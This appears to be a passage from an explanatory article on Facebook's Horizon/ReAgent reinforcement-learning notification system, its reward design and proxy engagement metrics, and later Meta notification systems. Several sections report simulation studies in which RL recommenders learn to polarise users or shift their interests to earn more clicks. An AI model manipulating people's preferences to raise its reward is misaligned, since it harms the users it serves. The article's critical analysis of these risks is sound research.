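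A controller adjusted this system too, through a number called the effective factor. The system schedules the fewest notifications whose Q-value exceeds the person's lowest by at least that fraction of the gap between their lowest and highest Q-values. Suppose that scheduling zero, one, two or three notifications has Q-values of 2.0, 2.6, 2.9 and 3.0. With a factor of 1, the system schedules three. With a factor of 0.85, it needs a Q-value of at least 2.85 and schedules two. The factor mostly stayed between 0.75 and 1. Lowering it can only reduce a person's notifications or leave them unchanged, whereas the threshold in the send-or-drop model could also raise volume above what the reward favoured.

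Liu and colleagues tested the system on about 50 million users for each of five notification types and compared it with Facebook's existing handwritten rules:

| Notification type | Volume | Daily metrics | Daily metrics per notification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5.0% | +6.6% | +12% |
| 2 | −7.6% | +11.7% | +19% |
| 3 | +0.9% | +17.2% | +16% |
| 4 | −5% | neutral | +5% |
| 5 | +6.3% | +12.3% | +6% |

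Efficiency per notification rose in all five cases, but volume fell for three types and rose for two. Product teams set the target volume, and the engineers tuned it along with the reward weights over two or three rounds of A/B tests, until product managers and others accepted the trade-off. The changes in volume therefore reflect those choices as well as what the model learned. When the team tried a reward with no penalty, efficiency fell below that of the old rules, and the team stopped the experiment early.

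The paper doesn't name the notification types or define the daily metrics. In a breakdown for one type, the size of the gain depended heavily on the metric. One metric rose by between 3.8 and 16.5 percent, depending on how active people were, while the other rose by between 0.03 and 0.11 percent. The first may measure something narrow, such as responses to that type of notification, and the second something broad, such as visits to Facebook.

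In the same breakdown, volume fell by 20.6 percent for highly active people, 15.9 percent for moderately active people and 10.8 percent for the least active. This fits the idea that frequent visitors need fewer reminders, but the researchers grouped people by their activity during the experiment, which the notifications could have changed. The cuts are larger than the overall fall for any of the five types in the main results, so these figures probably come from a different run or period.

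Handwritten rules are a weaker baseline than the supervised models that Horizon replaced elsewhere. Some of the improvement may come from tailoring the frequency to each person, which a simpler model could also do. Meta (2022) later reported that Instagram sent substantially fewer notifications when it targeted incremental impact than when it used a click-prediction model, with no decline in engagement.

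### Video, Messenger and stickers

For 360-degree video, Horizon chose the bitrate, the amount of data used for each second of video, based on the available bandwidth and how much video the device had already loaded. Facebook's announcement said this improved image quality. Gauci and colleagues reported that it used less data without harming the viewing experience, because of better buffering and prefetching. Both could be true, since loading less unwatched video frees bandwidth for the parts people watch. Neither account gives figures or describes the system Horizon replaced.

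VentureBeat reported that the suggestions Horizon filtered for M, the Messenger assistant, included translations, Spotify songs and Food Network recipes. Facebook said M had become "smarter and highly personalized" but reported no measurements. Its one example was that M might show a suggestion more often if people used that suggestion more often, which a simple click counter could also do.

In 2019, Facebook claimed that ReAgent made sticker recommendations more varied without reducing meaningful interactions. That claim is at least testable. Facebook contrasted ReAgent with systems that show everyone the same popular stickers, but it didn't say whether its own earlier system had worked that way or how it had tested the change.

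### Billions of decisions and the News Feed

Facebook's figure of "tens of billions" of decisions a day measures how much the system was used, not how good its decisions were. When ReAgent launched, VentureBeat quoted a looser figure of billions from Srinivas Narayanan, Facebook's head of applied research. Neither source explains what counts as one decision. If dropping a notification counts, the total can grow very large without anyone seeing a result. Gauci said the system processed billions of page notifications and rejected most of them. Liu and colleagues put Facebook's monthly users at about 2.5 billion, so 20 billion decisions a day would be only about eight per monthly user.

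Facebook's post uses the figure twice, first for the whole toolkit and then for "more personalized experiences on News Feed", with stickers as the example. The post doesn't say that ReAgent was ranking the feed, though the second use could suggest it. Facebook listed predicting what kinds of content to show each person among its plans, and a year earlier it had described video recommendations as an application it was still exploring. The notes to Gauci's TWIML interview don't mention the feed, and according to CoRecursive, the News Feed team was only starting to use ReAgent in 2021. The public record documents the use of Horizon and ReAgent for notifications and a few kinds of recommendation, but not for ranking the News Feed as a whole.

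## What the rewards measured and what they left out

A tap, a comment or a visit can be a poor measure of a notification's value for three reasons. The person might have done the same thing without the notification. The notification might have effects that appear only later, such as making the person more likely to ignore their phone. Or the measure might count activity when the aim is to benefit the person, who can spend an hour in a comment thread and regret it.

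### What the algorithm could correct

Horizon's notification model compared the Q-values of sending and dropping a notification, which kept it from crediting notifications for visits that would have happened anyway. It also accounted for later effects, as far ahead as the discount factor reached. When someone gets tired of notifications and turns them off, notifications can no longer prompt visits, so a model trained on enough such cases should lower its estimate for sending. Irritation that never changes what a person does has no effect on the estimate. The penalty on each send didn't measure irritation either, since Gauci and colleagues say it was meant to control volume.

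A better learning algorithm can't close the gap between activity and benefit, because the gap comes from the reward. Suppose one alert tells someone that a cousin has had a baby. They open the app, write congratulations and close it. Another alert points to a quarrel in a neighbourhood group, and they go back six times over two days to argue. A click model that gives each alert a 40 percent chance of a tap ranks them equally. A model that gets one point per comment and counts later comments scores the quarrel alert six and the baby alert one. Those scores are correct under that reward, because the quarrel alert did cause the extra activity. More accurate estimates of what an alert causes, including its delayed effects, can therefore make a badly chosen reward more harmful.

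Besides changing the reward weights, engineers could run Horizon's offline evaluation on each metric separately. This would reveal a policy that raised comments while lowering another metric, if the log included that metric. Survey answers are the obvious metric to add, but Gauci told CoRecursive that part of the challenge with page owners was to measure the value they got without asking them. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) drew on a workshop of platform staff and academics. Five of the seven platforms represented there were using surveys about individual posts, asking, for example, whether a post was worth the person's time. Several had trained models to predict the answers, and one reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, which means the predictions account for only about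 4 percent of the variation in what people say.

### The meaningful-interactions metric

Facebook's best-known attempt at a better proxy came in January 2018, ten months before it announced Horizon. In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018), then head of the News Feed, wrote that ranking would prioritize posts that spark conversations and meaningful interactions between people. Facebook internally called the metric "meaningful social interactions" (MSI).

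Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" metric was a weighted sum, like Horizon's reward. The Wall Street Journal (2021) obtained internal documents about it, and *What the Facebook Papers Taught Us About Affect and Design* quotes the point values the newspaper reported. A like was worth 1 point, a reaction or a reshare without text was worth 5, and a significant comment, message or reshare was worth 30. Multipliers adjusted the points for the relationship between the people involved.

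Staff put together the first version of the metric in just over a month, according to an internal note from December 2017 reported by CNN Business. The note raised the question of how rigorous research could determine so quickly how much a like should count relative to a comment. A Facebook spokeswoman told CNN Business that a significant amount of research had gone into the metric and that the company had tested several versions before launch.

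Critics pointed out that arguments produce comments too. The Journal reported on an email in which BuzzFeed's Jonah Peretti described the success of a BuzzFeed post mocking white people. The post drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while articles on self-care and animals had trouble reaching readers. At 30 points each, 16,000 significant comments are worth the same as 480,000 likes. Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history* reports that Facebook defended the change and attributed partisan divisions to history. But Cunningham and colleagues record that in 2021 Facebook stopped promoting political posts based on predicted comments and shares.

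Gauci told CoRecursive that the vast majority of comments on Facebook are congratulations or something similar. Even if that is true, the extra comments that a ranking change brings in may be different. It is unclear whether the "meaningful interactions" in the Horizon paper were the News Feed's metric. If they were, the notification model could have received a far larger reward for an alert about a heated thread than for one about a friend's holiday photo.

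### A year with fewer notifications

Facebook once tracked the effects of a notification policy for more than a year. It filtered some people's notifications to leave only the relevant ones, and compared these people with a control group. According to *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), their time spent on Facebook fell at first, but after a year it was higher than in the control group. Meta published the experiment in 2022 on its Analytics at Meta blog, and claimed in the title that user satisfaction had also increased.

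One explanation is that people open more alerts once they have learned that alerts are usually worth opening. The summary gives no figures and doesn't explain how Facebook judged relevance, so it is unknown whether a Horizon or ReAgent model did the filtering. If a model's training data covers only the early drop in use, the model will learn that fewer notifications mean less activity, even if it accounts for future rewards. Facebook trained its model for page administrators on several weeks of data.

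Such reversals seem to be uncommon. Sigerson and colleagues based their paper on a workshop where 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities largely agreed that short-run and long-run effects have the same sign. The experts also thought the published literature overstates the number of reversals because reversals are more interesting. At Netflix, the decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months in 95 percent of 200 tests, although two months may be too short to catch a reversal like Facebook's.

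The participants considered reversals more likely when a change affects the quality or relevance of content, as notification filtering does. In another Facebook experiment, people whose feeds had fewer quality controls were more active after one month but less active after two years. Extra prompting doesn't always reduce long-term use, though. When Pinterest tested badges, which show that an app has something new, daily users rose by 7 percent at first and were still up by 2.5 percent in the long run.

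One participant at the workshop described how a team can game a retention metric with notifications. Suppose that in past experiments, changes that raised engagement at 7 days also raised it at 60 days. A team that wants to raise engagement at day 60 could then use day 7 as its target and send everyone a notification every seven days. Engagement on day 7 would rise, but it would no longer predict engagement on day 60, because people would be responding to the alert rather than a better product. The weekly and monthly gains that Gauci and colleagues reported for page administrators could have a similar problem. If those metrics counted active people, one well-timed alert a week could keep someone in the weekly count.

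Satisfaction is harder to change than usage. Cunningham and colleagues found that ranking changes seldom affect satisfaction or well-being enough for a typical experiment to detect. A gain in satisfaction in Facebook's year-long test would therefore be notable, but satisfaction changes too slowly to be of much use in retraining a model every day.

### Systems that change what people want

A recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve its score by predicting better or by making its users more predictable. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examined what happens when an algorithm changes the population it learns from, by altering people's interests or driving some people away.

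Krueger and colleagues built a simulated news service in which showing an article always increased the user's interest in its topic. Some drift was therefore certain, and the experiment tested whether the training method would add to it. They compared ordinary training with population-based training, which repeatedly replaces the worst 20 percent of a group of models with altered copies of the best. The models trained with the population-based method became accurate sooner, and their users' interests changed faster and further. Rotating models among copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own influence, had worked in simpler tests but failed here.

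Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulated a recommender that used basic Q-learning, without a neural network. It made 30 recommendations in a row to one of five invented users, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The "strong left" user started with a 40 percent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 percent chance for the others. Each article from the opposing side made the user more likely to click on articles from their own side.

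The trained policy used about the first quarter of the session to identify which side a user was on. It then showed mostly articles from the opposing side for another quarter, and spent the second half collecting clicks from the now more partisan user. An illustrative calculation shows how this can increase total clicks. Showing eight opposing articles loses 8 × (0.4 − 0.1) = 2.4 expected clicks, but if that raises the chance of a click from 0.4 to 0.6 for the next 15 articles, the policy gains 3. A crude comparison policy that didn't deliberately use polarisation scored about as well, yet repeated training kept producing the polarising policy.

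*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) also studied simulated users. RL drove their preferences towards a single point, and a short-sighted recommender did so less strongly. The paper scores each policy by how far preferences move from where they would have gone under random recommendations. On that score, RL did 35 percent worse than the short-sighted policy, which did 40 percent worse than a policy with a penalty for such shifts. Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much harmful influence of this kind occurs in practice. Their paper and Kasirzadeh and Evans's both cite the Horizon paper, but as an example of RL in industry, not of manipulation.

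More recent work comes from real products, and some of it treats changing people's habits as the goal. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes an audio recommender based on the hypothesis that recommendations contribute to long-term satisfaction by forming listening habits. The recommender increased engagement in repeated A/B tests. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes rewards that Pinterest has deployed for several long-term outcomes, including whether people adopt uses beyond their established interests.

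However, a lasting change in behaviour doesn't prove that people's preferences have changed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) analyses a field experiment in which a temporary campaign showed people content the recommender had seldom served them. Their feeds changed afterwards because the system had learned more from their responses about what they already liked.

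### How far the objection applies to Horizon

Horizon's notification model had much less scope than a simulated news recommender. It could only send or drop each candidate alert, not write alerts or choose political sources. It could still shape what people heard about by letting some kinds of alert through and blocking others, but it mainly influenced how often they picked up the phone and opened the app.

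That influence was part of the design, since Facebook built Horizon for problems in which an action affects later rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans consider it legitimate for a recommender to earn reward by changing recorded behaviour, such as recent clicks, but call it tampering if it does so by changing the interests behind that behaviour. A log of visits doesn't show which has happened, because an alert that reminds someone of a group they enjoy and one that feeds a compulsive habit both bring the person back sooner.

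The send penalty limits this kind of influence without ruling it out. Suppose an alert costs 0.10 and strengthens a habit that adds 0.005 to the reward at every later candidate. The habit is then worth

0.005 × γ / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 this comes to 0.045, so the habit alone doesn't justify the alert. With γ = 0.99 it comes to 0.495, nearly five times the penalty. Gauci and colleagues don't give the notification model's discount factor. The threshold controller kept total volume steady, so the model couldn't send everyone more alerts, but it could still shift alerts towards the people whose habits were easiest to change.

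Daily offline training offers limited protection against a model learning to influence users. Krueger and colleagues note that engineers often use offline training to hide the incentive to do so, and call the approach potentially brittle. Horizon didn't hide the incentive, because its Q-values included later rewards and each day's log recorded how people had responded to the previous model. Offline training did slow any such influence, because the model couldn't test a person's reactions minute by minute and each release had to stay close to the last. But small changes can still add up over a year of daily releases.

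Replacing RL with a click model wouldn't remove the problem. In the simulated news service, each model learned only to predict the next click, and selecting among the models added to the drift. A product team that tries several click models and keeps the one with the best retention is making a similar selection by hand.

Gauci and colleagues report no test of whether the notification model changed people's habits or preferences, but such a test is feasible. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits on how far a system may shift a person's preferences, both in total and in one step. Where preferences can't be observed, it suggests comparing what people do in a fixed situation, which here could be a week without notifications. If people whose notifications the model had controlled for months opened Facebook much more often that week than a control group, the notifications had probably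 changed their habits. Researchers would still have to ask them whether they welcomed the change.

### Gauci's reply to *The Social Dilemma*

CoRecursive's host asked Gauci about *The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 documentary critical of social media companies. Gauci hadn't seen it, but he knew some of the people in it and thought there was a lot of truth to it. He objected to what he called an "assumption of guilt" about the companies' intent. In his experience, Facebook was under little pressure to maximise revenue and would trade some of its margin for value to users "in a heartbeat". He said he had been in enough meetings to see that the intent was good, but that value was very difficult to quantify.

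Gauci was talking about his employer, and he acknowledged that he didn't work on the social science himself. The page team's goal of sending fewer notifications fits his account. But the case against proxy metrics holds even when engineers mean well. If they can't measure benefit, they will reward what they can measure, and Gauci agreed that a massive machine-learning engine then optimises that measure as far as it can. He advised people to keep an eye on how much time they spend on their phones, which leaves users to make up for whatever the reward omits.

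### Meta's later notification systems

The Instagram system that cut notifications without a decline in engagement, which Meta described in 2022, estimates incremental value without RL. The existing click model sent many of its daily digests of stories to active people who would have seen the stories anyway. The team ran an experiment that dropped each eligible digest with a probability of 50 percent, then trained a neural network on the results to predict

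uplift = P(active if sent) − P(active if dropped)

The system sends the digests with the highest uplift. To keep volume steady, it ranks each score among all scores, so a target of 30 percent means sending the top 30 percent.

Randomly deciding whether to send each digest gives clearer evidence of cause than logs from a policy that explores only occasionally. But the method scores each digest separately, without adding up its effects on later decisions. Meta recognised one delayed risk, that some people who are active because of their notifications could drift away without them, but the model still predicts activity.

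Instagram's diversity-aware ranking, which Meta described in 2025, deals with a different delayed cost. Models trained on clicks and time spent can keep choosing the same friend or the same type of content because it worked before. Meta acknowledged that this can make notifications feel spammy and lead people to disable them. The new system lowers a candidate's score if it resembles recent notifications:

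final score = engagement score × (1 − w₁p₁) × (1 − w₂p₂) × …

Each p is 1 if the candidate is too similar in a respect such as its author, and 0 otherwise, and w sets the strength of the penalty. With weights of 0.3 for a repeated author and 0.2 for a repeated type of content, the score of a candidate that repeats both falls from 0.80 to 0.80 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.45. Engineers set these penalties by hand, whereas a long-horizon model would have to learn how much to penalize repetition from people's reactions. Meta reported fewer notifications and a higher click-through rate but gave no figures.

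Meta's *Facebook Notifications AI system*, a public description updated in March 2025, lists the predictions used for Facebook's notifications. They include the chances that a person will tap a push notification, open the app, react to the content, or turn off push notifications as a result. Turning them off can be a sign that the interruptions bother people, but Meta doesn't disclose how much a likely opt-out counts against a likely tap.

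Another prediction on the list is whether the person wants to receive the notification, which sounds closer to benefit. The signals Meta names for it are past taps, the type of device, and the time since the person was last active or last viewed notifications. Meta doesn't explain how it determined what people wanted in the training examples. Opt-outs can't show this reliably, because someone who finds most alerts annoying may keep them on for fear of missing a message from family.
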